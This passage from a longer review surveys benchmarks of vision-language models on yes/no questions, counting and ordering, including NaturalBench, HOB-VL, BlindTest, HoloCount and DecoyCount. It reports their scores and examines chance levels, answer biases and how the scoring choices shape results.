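| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
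| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The gap between o3 and humans grows from 11 points on single questions to 37 on whole sets of four. Most of that growth comes from requiring every answer in a set to be right, since o3's set score is almost exactly what its single-question accuracy predicts. Weaker models pass fewer sets than they would if their errors were independent. This happens when a model tends to repeat one answer, because giving the same answer to all four questions always gets two right and never completes a set.

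The researchers measured how much of the error came from this bias. For each set, they shifted the threshold between yes and no until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's score on whole sets rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment also makes guessing easier, since there are only six ways to place two yes answers among four questions, so a random choice succeeds 17% of the time instead of 6%. That accounts for only a small part of the gain. The models often had the information needed to tell the pictures apart but lost it when choosing between yes and no. However, the adjustment depends on knowing that the answers are balanced within each set, and a single question about a single photograph has no such set.

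A low score on NaturalBench can reflect failures other than reasoning. The benchmark labels each item with one to eight skills, from recognising an object to logic and counting, and a model can fail a set through any of them. GPT-4o had particular trouble with comparison and with the direction people or things face. The photographs are also a selected sample, because the method looked for pairs that confuse image-matching models.

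Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores, for 11 open models, in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*. They give accuracy on single questions and joint accuracy, which counts two linked questions as correct only if both answers are right.

| Model | Single questions | Two linked answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0% | 57.1% |
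| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.4% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.0% | 37.2% |

InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL scored lower than the versions they replaced. The best of these small models come close to GPT-4o, which got 64.4% of pairs right when the images differed and 66.4% when the questions differed. Neither set of results includes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

Gu and colleagues also applied linked scoring to NegBench, a test of captions that contain negation. InternVL3-8B picked the right caption from a list for 93.2% of the MSCOCO pictures. When it judged the captions one at a time, it accepted the right one and rejected all the others for 54.1% of the pictures. Tan and colleagues' bird test showed the same pattern, but the difficulty in NegBench is logical.

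### MathYN and negated twins

Vague recognition helps a model less with diagrams and graphs than with photographs. On the mathematical images in HallusionBench, 17 open models averaged 45.1%, against 58.3% across all of its static image categories. In response to these results, Song, Wang and Song (2026) built MathYN, which they present in *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* They took yes/no and two-option questions from three benchmarks and kept the 169 that four annotators unanimously judged to be mathematical. For each one, they wrote a negated version about the same image with the opposite answer, for a total of 338 questions.

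They asked four open models for a direct answer, and then for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.5% to 81.7% on single questions and from 66.3% to 74.0% on pairs. The pair counts below show why the gain on pairs was larger. They are calculated from the published percentages and assume that every reply contained a readable yes or no. Counts for direct answers come before the arrow, and counts for step-by-step answers come after it.

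| Model | Both right | Same answer to a question and its negation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 112 → 125 | 38 → 26 | 19 → 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 117 → 126 | 37 → 23 | 15 → 20 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95 → 103 | 41 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 70 → 31 | 60 → 126 | 39 → 12 |

For the first three models, reasoning removed contradictions but left the number of pairs with two wrong answers almost unchanged. A model that gets both answers wrong is consistent, but it has probably misread the diagram or misunderstood the mathematics. The numbers are small, with Qwen3-VL-8B gaining only 13 pairs. But Song and colleagues found a similar gain when they replaced Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with versions that have a thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

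By contrast, LLaVA-NeXT-8B did not follow the instruction to reason. It returned only a verdict, and gave the same one to both twins in 126 of the 169 pairs. Its accuracy on single questions fell only from 59.2% to 55.6%, so a test without twins would have barely shown the problem.

The researchers also replaced each image with the model's own written description of it. When answering directly, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 77.5% with the image to 68.9% with its description. Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning step by step, scored 82.3% from its description and 81.4% from the image, a difference of three questions. Some descriptions left out labels or geometric relations that the question depended on, and others contained errors, so this experiment does not cleanly separate perception from reasoning.

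### How HOB-VL builds its questions

HOB-VL (October 2026) comes closest to the idea that a yes/no question can state any condition. Each of its 6,000 questions combines ten visual statements, such as "Object A is blue", into one condition. Two thirds of the questions use 1,000 generated scenes, each with ten labelled circles, squares and triangles in six colours. The rest use 46 photographs. The correct answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half.

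In one kind of question, the ten statements form five pairs, and the answer is yes if the number of pairs in which both statements are true is odd. Suppose the first five statements are true and the others false. Two pairs are then completely true, so the answer is no. If the sixth statement were also true, there would be three, and the answer would be yes. Counting the true statements is not enough, because the answer depends on how they are paired. The model receives the rule written out with only "and", "or" and "not", rather than in this short form. The resulting conditions contain 54 to 370 statements and connectives, counting repetitions.

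Half of the questions are rewrites of the other half using De Morgan's laws, by which "the dog is brown and the cat is grey" means the same as "it is false that the dog is not brown or the cat is not grey". A program checked every rewrite against its original for all 1,024 combinations of facts. Each question comes in two formats. The symbolic format lists the statements and then gives a formula, with a median length of 371 words. The structured English format repeats the statements in full wherever they occur, with a median length of about 1,900 words.

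A companion task has 1,000 questions about the same photographs, answered with an object's label instead of yes or no. The model must find the only object that fits a description made of two to five spatial statements, such as "to the right of B and not above C".

### HOB-VL's results

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with thinking turned off or set to its minimum. Every score on the yes/no questions fell between 48.5% and 50.6% in both presentations. These scores are consistent with guessing. Guessing on 6,000 independent questions would give a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the error could be larger here because the questions share images and formulas. The table shows the results for the structured English presentation, with one model repeated in thinking mode.

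| Model | Yes/no accuracy | Share of yes answers | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2% | 13.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.5% | 80.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7% | 89.1% | 40.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX | 50.4% | 98.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.9% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.6% | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 49.7% | 2.1% | 24.3% |
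| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking on | 51.2% | 62.6% | 72.1% |

The yes/no scores are nearly identical, although DeepSeek Flash almost always answers no and GLM almost always answers yes. When the same models have to name the object, where guessing would succeed 16.9% of the time, their scores span 19 points. This is some evidence that yes/no accuracy missed real differences between the models, but the tasks differ in more than answer format. The naming questions have at most five statements, while the yes/no conditions have ten, most of them repeated many times.

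The naming scores also need careful interpretation. Nearly a quarter of DeepSeek's replies were invalid, for instance because they contained extra text, and about 32% of its valid replies were correct. A model can also rule out some candidates without looking at the image. For example, a description that places the object to the right of B excludes B itself.

The rewrites add less than they might seem to. When every reply is valid, the share of pairs with both answers right equals

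accuracy − ½ × (share of pairs with conflicting answers).

With accuracy fixed near 50%, this score measures only how often a model repeats its answer. GLM with thinking off scored best in structured English, at 49.5% of pairs, because it answered yes to almost every question.

Wang and colleagues tested only one model, GLM-4.6V-FlashX, with thinking mode, and its score on the symbolic questions rose from 48.6% to 63.5%. The gain was concentrated in questions that can be settled with few facts. The score rose from 45.7% to 82.6% where the certificate size was three or four and from 49.0% to 57.4% where it was five or six, but only from 51.4% to 51.6% where it was seven or more.

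Certificate size is not the only thing that differs between these groups, because each contains different kinds of condition.

| What the symbolic question tests | Certificate size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether eight short "or" conditions all hold | 3–6 | 40.8% | 86.2% |
| A chain of choices, where one fact determines which others matter | 4–5 | 50.6% | 80.5% |
| Whether 24 overlapping "or" conditions all hold | 4–8 | 45.9% | 58.4% |
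| Whether the number of fully true pairs is odd | 5–10 | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| Whether two groups of five have different majorities | 6 | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| Whether an odd number of the ten facts hold | 10 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| A misleading formula combined with an odd/even count | 7–10 | 53.4% | 47.4% |

At a certificate size of five, thinking GLM scored 75.0% on the chains of choices and 57.8% on the 24 overlapping conditions, so the kind of condition matters too. A model could also take a shortcut on the conditions in the first row, where a rule that looks at the best two of the ten facts is right for 68% to 84% of the possible combinations. The same kind of rule reaches only 62.5% on the chains of choices, so the 80.5% there is better evidence that the model combined several facts.

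GLM was more accurate with thinking on, but it gave conflicting answers to 36.5% of the symbolic pairs, up from 18.9% with thinking off. It got both answers right in 45.1% of pairs, while a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%.

### What a score at chance can mean

A model that scores 50% on HOB-VL may have misread the image, made errors in logic, failed to follow a long prompt, or lacked the space to work out the answer. The controls rule out some of these explanations for some of the models.

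All eight models were also at chance on the generated scenes, which contain only coloured shapes, so difficult photographs are not the cause. The evidence is stronger for GLM, because the same model with thinking on scored 86.2% on the easiest kind of condition. It could therefore recognise the colours and shapes. There is no such evidence for the other seven, and Wang and colleagues did not ask any model about the ten statements one at a time.

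Small errors of perception could also explain why thinking GLM fails on the hardest conditions. Suppose a model's logic is perfect, but it misreads each statement independently with probability e. On a question about whether an odd number of ten facts hold, it is still right if it makes an even number of mistakes, which has probability

½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)¹⁰].

With one misreading in 20 statements, this gives 67%. With one in eight, it gives 53%, about what GLM scored. One in eight would be a high error rate for coloured circles and squares, but nobody measured the actual rate.

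The rewrites rule out the version of this explanation in which Thinking GLM reasons perfectly but misreads the picture the same way each time. Such a model would give the same wrong answer to a question and its rewrite, but Thinking GLM's answers often conflicted. It therefore either made logical errors or read the same picture differently on different occasions. The rewrites provide very little evidence about the models that nearly always gave one answer, because such models rarely contradict themselves, whatever the cause of their errors.

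The benchmark partly controls for prompt length. The eight models did no better on the symbolic questions than on the structured English ones, which are typically five times as long, so wordiness alone does not explain their chance-level scores. Length did matter to thinking GLM, which scored 63.5% on the symbolic questions and 51.2% in structured English. In 536 of the 6,000 English cases, it used up its limit of 4,096 tokens before answering. Excluding those cases raises its English score to about 56%, still well below its symbolic score. The shortest condition in the benchmark has 54 parts, and the yes/no task has no questions with two or three statements, so it cannot show at what length the models start to fail.

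The forced short answer is the most plausible single cause of the low scores among the models without thinking. Seven of the eight were told to "Respond with exactly one word: Yes or No", which requires a model to evaluate the whole condition before it writes its first token. GPT-5.6 Luna did not receive that sentence and still scored at chance, so the sentence was not decisive, but Luna's prompt also asked for a yes or no and its thinking was off. GLM with thinking on received the same one-word instruction for its final answer and improved by 15 points on the symbolic questions, which suggests that the problem was a lack of space to work out the answer. That comparison covers only one model, and the thinking version also had a higher token limit.

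The test could separate misreading from faulty logic if it also asked about each of the ten statements separately and included a version that replaces the picture with a list of which statements are true. If a model answered the separate questions correctly but still scored 50% from the list, its logic would be at fault. *VQA-LOL* used the first of these checks in 2020, when it compared answers to combined questions with answers to their parts.

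## Counting tests that ask for a number

When a model has to answer "How many?" with a number, a wrong answer shows how far off the model was. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) combines such questions with a yes/no task in one benchmark, BlindTest. Its seven tasks involve simple shapes, and the researchers expected people to get all of them right. Five tasks ask for counts, one asks for a yes or no on whether two filled circles overlap or touch, and one asks which letter of a word has a red circle around it.

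The table gives the average accuracy of four strong models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It leaves out the letter task. The chance levels assume a guesser who knows the range of possible numbers.

| Task | Chance level | Average accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles overlap or touch? (yes/no) | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| How many nested squares? (2–5) | 25% | 75% | 67% |
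| How many times do two lines cross? (0–2) | 33% | 57% | 35% |
| How many single-colour paths join two stations? (1–3) | 33% | 49% | 23% |
| How many rows and columns in a grid? | 5% | 47% | 45% |
| How many overlapping circles? (5–9) | 20% | 39% | 24% |
| How many overlapping pentagons? (5–9) | 20% | 31% | 14% |

The yes/no score is the highest, with or without the correction, but it depends on which pictures are used. GPT-4o was right 18% of the time when the gap between the circles was one twentieth of their diameter, and 96% of the time when the gap was half their diameter.

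The models' wrong answers showed a bias toward "5" that accuracy scores alone would not reveal. The overlapping circles were arranged like the Olympic rings, and all four models were at least 83% accurate when there were five circles. With six or more, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" in 99.7% of its mistakes. Its accuracy over all the circle pictures was 20%, the same as random guessing, but its mistakes were not random. The other models also answered "5" much more often for circles than for pentagons, which do not form a famous emblem.

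These scores are out of date. OpenAI reported that its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini scored 90% on BlindTest when they could crop and enlarge the pictures, a figure that Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite in *Vision Language Models are Biased*.

### The steps of counting

To count things in a picture, a model has to find what the question names, decide what counts as one item, include each item once, and add them up. Any of these steps can fail. A model counting apples on a market stall might include plastic ones, treat a bag of six as one apple, miss an apple half hidden behind another, or lose track of the total. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, point out that scoring only the final number lumps all these failures together.

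Deciding what to count can be the hardest step. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives the example of a traffic photograph, which has one correct count for "vehicles", another for "parked cars" and a third for "moving cars". It treats a correct count of the wrong group of cars as a failure of reasoning.

Yes/no questions can skip some of the steps:

- "Is there an apple?" needs only the first step, and the search can stop at the first apple.
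- "Are there more than two apples?" needs three apples and no total.
- "Are there as many cups as saucers?" looks like a counting question, but a model can pair each cup with a saucer and check for leftovers without counting either.

Answering "Are there exactly six apples?" requires every step of counting when the right answer is yes, but because the question gives a number, the model may not have to decide what to count. If three apples lie in front of a mirror, a model asked "How many apples are there?" must choose between three and six, depending on whether it counts the reflections. A model that accepts both readings can answer yes to "Are there three apples?" without choosing.

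A model can also answer an open-ended counting question correctly without counting. Owusu and Sheshappanavar note that a model that writes its count as text, without marking any locations, can be right without having detected the objects. It could answer "How many legs does this dog have?" from general knowledge, or read the number of bottles off the label on their crate.

### One kind of shape, then several

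Plain drawings make the first two steps easy, so mistakes are more likely to come from the last two. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used triangles, squares and circles with black outlines on a white background. The shapes were all the same size and never overlapped. Each image contained one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the models had to give a number for every kind. The test had 200 questions for each number of kinds.

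Accuracy here is the share of the numbers that are exactly right, so a model that gets one of three numbers right earns a third of the credit. Guo and colleagues also report the relative error, which is

|model's number − true number| / true number,

averaged over all answers. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy, one kind | Accuracy, two kinds | Accuracy, three kinds | Relative error, one kind | Relative error, three kinds |
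|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% | 14% | 25% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably when there is one kind of shape and fail when there are several. "Reliably" overstates the result, since the best model was wrong 40% of the time on the easiest level. Its average relative error across all answers was only 4%, though, so its wrong answers were off by about 10% on average, or one shape in ten.

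The drop from one kind of shape to three is real, but crowding alone might explain it, because images with three kinds have on average three times as many shapes. Partial credit also makes the drop look smaller than it is. If Qwen2.5's errors were independent, it would get all three numbers right on only about 9% of the three-kind images (0.45³).

Guo and colleagues gave the models step-by-step instructions to count the shapes in the left half of the image, then those in the right half, and add the two. Seven of the eight models scored lower than on the original questions about images with one kind of shape, although it is unclear whether the new scores cover only such images.

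### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

A test can also check whether a model counts what is in an image or relies on memory of the usual number. Vo and colleagues took familiar subjects with well-known counts and altered them slightly. They gave the three-stripe Adidas logo a fourth stripe, gave dogs a fifth leg and birds a third, added or removed stars and stripes on flags and rows on game boards, and took pieces off chessboards. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

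All five models answered every question about the 66 unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy on the altered images averaged 17.05%. On the altered images, 75.7% of their answers were the familiar number and 7.3% were other wrong answers. A model that was simply bad at counting would answer six about as often as four for a five-legged dog.

The 17% average covers six counting tasks and one set of yes/no questions about optical illusions, such as whether two lines are parallel. Half of the illusions are in their well-known form, and half are changed so that the answer reverses. The models mostly repeated the well-known answer, getting about 78% of the well-known versions right and 24% of the changed ones. Their 51% average on the illusions therefore looks like guessing on a balanced yes/no test, even though it wasn't. The average over the six counting tasks is 11%, with accuracy of 2%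 for legs and 26% for chess pieces.

Vo and colleagues also tried a yes/no version of the altered images, with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about all of the original images and 25.1% of the altered ones. On an equal mix of the two, they would score 62.6%, or 25% after correction for guessing. The yes/no format therefore did not solve the problem, and on the altered images the models did much worse than a coin flip. But the question contains the familiar number, so a model might say yes from memory or from a general bias toward yes. The test did not include the matching question, "Is this an animal with 5 legs?", which would have helped to separate these two explanations.

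Removing the background from the altered images, or changing it substantially, raised the average to 38.1% and more than halved the share of familiar answers. The models could therefore count many of these things when less of the picture resembled the original. Measurements also indicate that the number of legs was available in the models' vision encoders. Adding examples of animals with extra legs to the prompt did not help, and o4-mini gained only two points from tools, which it used on 30% of the questions. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

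Newer models are better at counting the parts shown in an image instead of giving the usual number from memory. HoloCount, a benchmark from July 2026, includes a similar set of 163 questions about animals and objects with the wrong number of parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.6% of them correctly, while many open models still scored between 20% and 50%.

### Broader collections of counting questions

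CountQA, released in 2025, has 1,528 questions about cluttered real photographs. The best of the fifteen models tested at its release got 42.9% right. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Models have become much better at ordinary counting in photographs, but GPT-6 Astra still got about one question in six wrong.

*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) sorts 2,480 questions into 20 subsets at three levels. Semantic counting covers plain counts and counts restricted by colour, material, size or action. Analytical counting adds another step, such as counting only inside a marked region, adding two groups, or finding how many more apples than oranges there are. Robustness testing covers crowded, tiny or partly hidden objects, aerial views, lookalikes, absent objects and the altered animals. Models had to reply with a single integer, and only exact answers counted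 as correct.

The table gives averages over the subsets at each level, calculated from the published scores with equal weight for each subset.

| Model | Semantic | Analytical | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85% | 77% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 79% | 69% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 53% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 41% | 40% |

Apart from the questions about absent objects, plain counting is the easiest subset for most of the open models. Qwen3.5-397B, which had the highest overall score of any model (76.9%), got 92.9% of it right. Deng and colleagues argue that the drop on analytical questions shows a weakness in reasoning and arithmetic more than in perception. This is only partly convincing, because a question like "How many more apples than oranges?" requires two correct counts. A model that gets 90.7% of plain counts right would be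 expected to get about 82% of the differences right (0.907²) even with perfect arithmetic. Qwen3.5-27B, which has that plain score, got 76.0%, so most of its drop could come from having to count twice. The argument is much stronger for InternVL3.5-38B, which fell from 79.7% to 35.0%, far below the 64% expected from two counts.

Crowded pictures remain the hardest. In this subset, a program scatters symbols over a blank background, and Qwen3.5-27B counted them exactly in only 20.0% of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 49.0% exactly right and 79.0% within 5% of the true number. Other models that Deng and colleagues examined more closely were off by 33 to 50 symbols on average. Deng and colleagues conclude that models systematically undercount in crowded scenes, but their average, the mean absolute error, doesn't show whether counts were too high or too low.

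The 250 questions about absent objects resemble POPE's, but they use "How many?" instead of "Is there?" and the correct answer is zero. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96.4% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much better at counting crowded symbols, answered 55.2% correctly. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for detailed descriptions makes the stronger models overconfident that an object is present. The wording could also contribute, since "How many?" implies that there is at least one.

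Six Qwen3.5 models, from 4B to 397B, gained between 10.6 and 15.4 points with thinking mode on.

Like most counting benchmarks, HoloCount consists mainly of small numbers. Its median answer is 3 and 65% of its answers lie between 1 and 5, so failures on larger numbers barely affect the total. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 100 synthetic videos for each of 26 numbers between 5 and 50. Each video shows cubes or spheres of one colour while the camera turns. None of the 16 models tested gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time. Each model was accurate on its own particular set of numbers and nearly always wrong on the numbers next to them, so difficulty did not simply grow with the count. This pattern was visible only because every number appeared equally often. The videos are harder than still images because objects move out of view.

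### How DecoyCount works

Zhang and colleagues built DecoyCount to identify why a model gives a wrong count. Each of its 1,586 images has a true count and one or more decoys, which are wrong counts that something in the picture suggests. If six bottles sit in packaging printed with "24", the decoy is 24. If a mirror shows the objects again, the decoy may be twice the true number. Annotators wrote down the decoys before any model was tested on the images, so a model that answers 24 very probably took the number from the packaging.

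There are seven families of decoy. Three concern what belongs in the count: lookalikes, duplicates such as reflections, and wrong units such as groups or parts. Two provide a ready-made answer, either a printed number or a familiar count that the picture contradicts. The last two discourage counting one by one, because the objects form a regular pattern or a dense, irregular field.

The way the images were selected affects how the scores should be interpreted. Zhang and colleagues gave 2,100 candidate images to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They kept an image only if all three models gave a wrong number and at least one gave a decoy as its answer. Reviewers then counted without seeing the recorded answers and removed ambiguous images. Their review also led them to correct 121 counts and replace 79 images.

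DecoyCount consists of questions that three strong models had failed, so its scores don't estimate how often a model miscounts in everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three, scored 19.0% in a separate test on an earlier version of the set, presumably in part because a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. Every model with a CountQA score scored 41 to 54 points lower on DecoyCount. However, models ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over nine models, so the selection of questions does not seem to have favoured particular developers much.

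### What a hint about the counting rule changes

Each image comes with a plain question and a second version of it that also states the counting rule but does not give the answer away. The rule might tell the model to disregard printed numbers, for example, or to leave reflections out of the count. The table shows the average of three runs.

| Model | Correct, plain question | Correct, with the rule | Decoy, plain question | Decoy, with the rule |
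|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% | 40.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% | 37.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1% | 32.9% | 55.2% | 36.7% |

Five of the six models gave a decoy more often than the true number. The rule raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points, so the models could count correctly in many cases once the rule specified what to count.

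Zhang and colleagues checked whether any extra instruction would help as much as the right rule. GPT-6 Astra gained 3.1 points when told to "count carefully", 1.7 with a rule meant for a different family of decoy, and 22.1 with the right rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 2.3, 2.4 and 12.1 points respectively. Printed numbers were an exception, since almost any instruction about counting made the models less likely to copy the label.

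The effect of the rule differs greatly between families. The next table combines all six models.

| What misleads the model | Correct, plain question | Correct, with the rule | Wrong answers that match a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed number | 30.7% | 54.5% | 81.4% |
| Reflection or picture of an object | 30.4% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| Familiar count | 23.0% | 41.9% | 76.1% |
| Wrong unit | 24.0% | 44.6% | 65.7% |
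| Lookalike | 28.1% | 38.9% | 61.5% |
| Regular pattern | 33.6% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| Dense or irregular field | 30.8% | 32.5% | 21.5% |

In the last row, a hint barely improves accuracy, and most wrong answers are ordinary miscounts, in which the models identify the right things to count but skip some or count them more than once. In the second row, the models often count accurately but include the wrong things. One model can have much more of one problem than the other. Without help, GPT-6 Astra got 59.3% of the dense fields right but only 26.4% of the reflections, which rose to 71.6% with the rule.

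Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from the rule to a gap between how models count by default and how people expect them to, but it could also mean that the plain questions are ambiguous. When they replaced "are there" with "are visible" in nearly all of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 39.6%, with 246 answers changing from wrong to right and 135 from right to wrong. The reviewers had removed the images they found ambiguous, so ambiguity is less likely to explain most of the gain, but a person who answers "six" to a question about apples and their reflections is not obviously wrong.

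### Scenarios that give the count a purpose

To test for ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues wrote a third version of each question that gave the count a purpose. For example, if someone wants to give each friend two CDs, a CD's reflection in a mirror clearly doesn't count. Accuracy barely changed. On the 1,470 questions with valid answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.7%, both within three percentage points of their scores on the plain questions. With the scenario added, models correctly answered between 11.9% and 32.7% of the questions they had got wrong in plain form, depending on the family, with the largest gains for reflections and pictures of objects.

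Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing context is not the main cause of the errors. The experiment is weaker than it looks, because the scenarios also add arithmetic and often a second image. With the scenarios, the models got wrong between 34.4% and 52.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For reflections, about a third of the wrong answers were fixed and about a third of the right ones lost. If the extra steps spoiled the same share of the answers that the context had corrected, the context alone would have settled the count in about half of the failures (0.327/0.656). A scenario that ended in the same plain question, with no arithmetic, would be a cleaner test.

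### Model size, thinking and tools

Larger models and longer thinking both raised accuracy on DecoyCount. In experiments with two generations of Qwen models, they also widened the gap between the plain question and the question with the rule.

| Model and setting | Plain question | With the rule | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 14.1% | 22.9% | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13.4 | 1.7 |
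| Qwen3.8 Flash Next, thinking off | 12.7% | 21.6% | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next, unlimited thinking | 27.2% | 48.0% | 20.8 | 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues take the wider gap as evidence that greater ability doesn't teach a model to choose the intended way of counting. The last column suggests a milder reading, since the rule multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor in all four rows and the gap grew mostly because the scores did. The types of error support their view better. Between the 4B and 27B versions, the share of answers matching a decoy rose from 43.8% to 50.7%, while other wrong answers fell from 42.2% to 29.9%. Vo and colleagues saw a similar tendency in two families of open models, where larger versions gave the familiar number more often than smaller ones.

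Tools had mixed effects. When it could write and run code, GPT-6 Sol improved from 27.3% to 35.7% on the plain questions and from 46.7% to 57.7% with the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed on the plain questions, from 32.9% to 31.8%. Adding SAM3, a tool that outlines objects in an image, to a Qwen model that could already run code raised its plain score from 30.0% to 33.6%, while its score with the rule fell from 56.6% to 55.7%. SAM3 narrowed the gap most for dense fields and regular patterns, where the hard part is finding every instance. Each setting with tools ran only once, and small changes such as Claude Opus 5.5's drop are within the normal variation between runs.

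### What a number reveals and what it leaves open

DecoyCount's results show how much a yes/no version could hide. GPT-6 Astra gave the true number 43.1% of the time, a decoy 40.2% of the time and some other number 16.7% of the time. If every image had one decoy and the model answered "Are there exactly m?" from the same counts, it would be right 43.1% of the time when m was the true number and 59.8% of the time when m was the decoy, for an average of 51%. If the tester instead chose false numbers the model would never give, the average would be 72%. Neither score would show that the model gave a decoy in about two out of five pictures.

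With a numeric answer, a tester can also see how far off a count is and whether it is too high or too low. Published results usually give less attention to the direction of the error, because relative and absolute errors drop the sign.

A model can give the correct number without counting correctly. If it misses one of four ducks and counts another twice, it still answers "four". A decoy answer can be ambiguous too. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may be relying on memory, or it may have looked carefully and missed a leg. The lopsided errors that Vo and colleagues found make memory the better explanation overall, but they don't show how a model reached any single answer.

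A tester can't tell from the total alone which step failed. Deng and colleagues suggest that models also mark the location of each object they count, so that a tester can see whether a model counted a lookalike, counted one object twice or missed one.

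## Tests of ordering and sorting

Ordering tasks require very different amounts of work. In a comparison, the model says which of two items comes first, for instance whether the cat or the dog is further left. In an N-th item question, it finds the item at a given position, as in "Which animal is third from the left?" In full sorting, it lists every item in order. With five items, the three tasks have 2, 5 and 120 possible answers. Picking the largest item is an N-th item question with N = 1, and the model doesn't need to order the rest.

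### Scoring an order

Suppose the correct order of five objects is A, B, C, D, E and a model answers A, C, B, D, E. Its exact-match accuracy is 0%, the same as for a completely wrong list. The other common score is the share of pairs in the correct order, which is 90% here because the model reversed only one of the ten pairs, B and C. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the share of correct pairs always equals (τ + 1)/2. A random order gets 50% of pairs right on average.

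FactoryBench gives partial credit for each object in its correct place, which produces a third result. Moving the last object to the front, as in the answer E, A, B, C, D, leaves 60% of the pairs in the right order but no object in its correct place.

In practice too, a model can do well on pairs and badly on complete rankings. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models rank drawn angles by size, with about ten angles in a typical picture. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered 88.5% of the pairs correctly, but every model got less than 16% of the complete rankings right. Ten angles form 45 pairs, so 88.5% accuracy leaves about five pairs wrong per picture.

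The pair score in that study covers only valid rankings, which list every item exactly once. Qwen3-VL-30B gave valid rankings for both the original picture and a shaded copy in only 95 of 200 cases, so its pair score of 59.7% leaves out many failures that exact match counts as wrong.

### Picking one out of four

*CompareBench* (Cai, 2025) tests comparison with 1,200 four-option questions. Half show a grid of four photographs and ask which contains the most or fewest objects of some kind. Another 200 concern the length, width, height, thickness or diameter of labelled objects, and 100 concern distance from the camera or height above the ground. The last 300 ask which of four pictures comes earliest. A later revision of the paper covers nine commercial models, which had to reply with one letter.

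| Model | Quantity | Geometry | Space | Time | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.0% | 87.5% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.2% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
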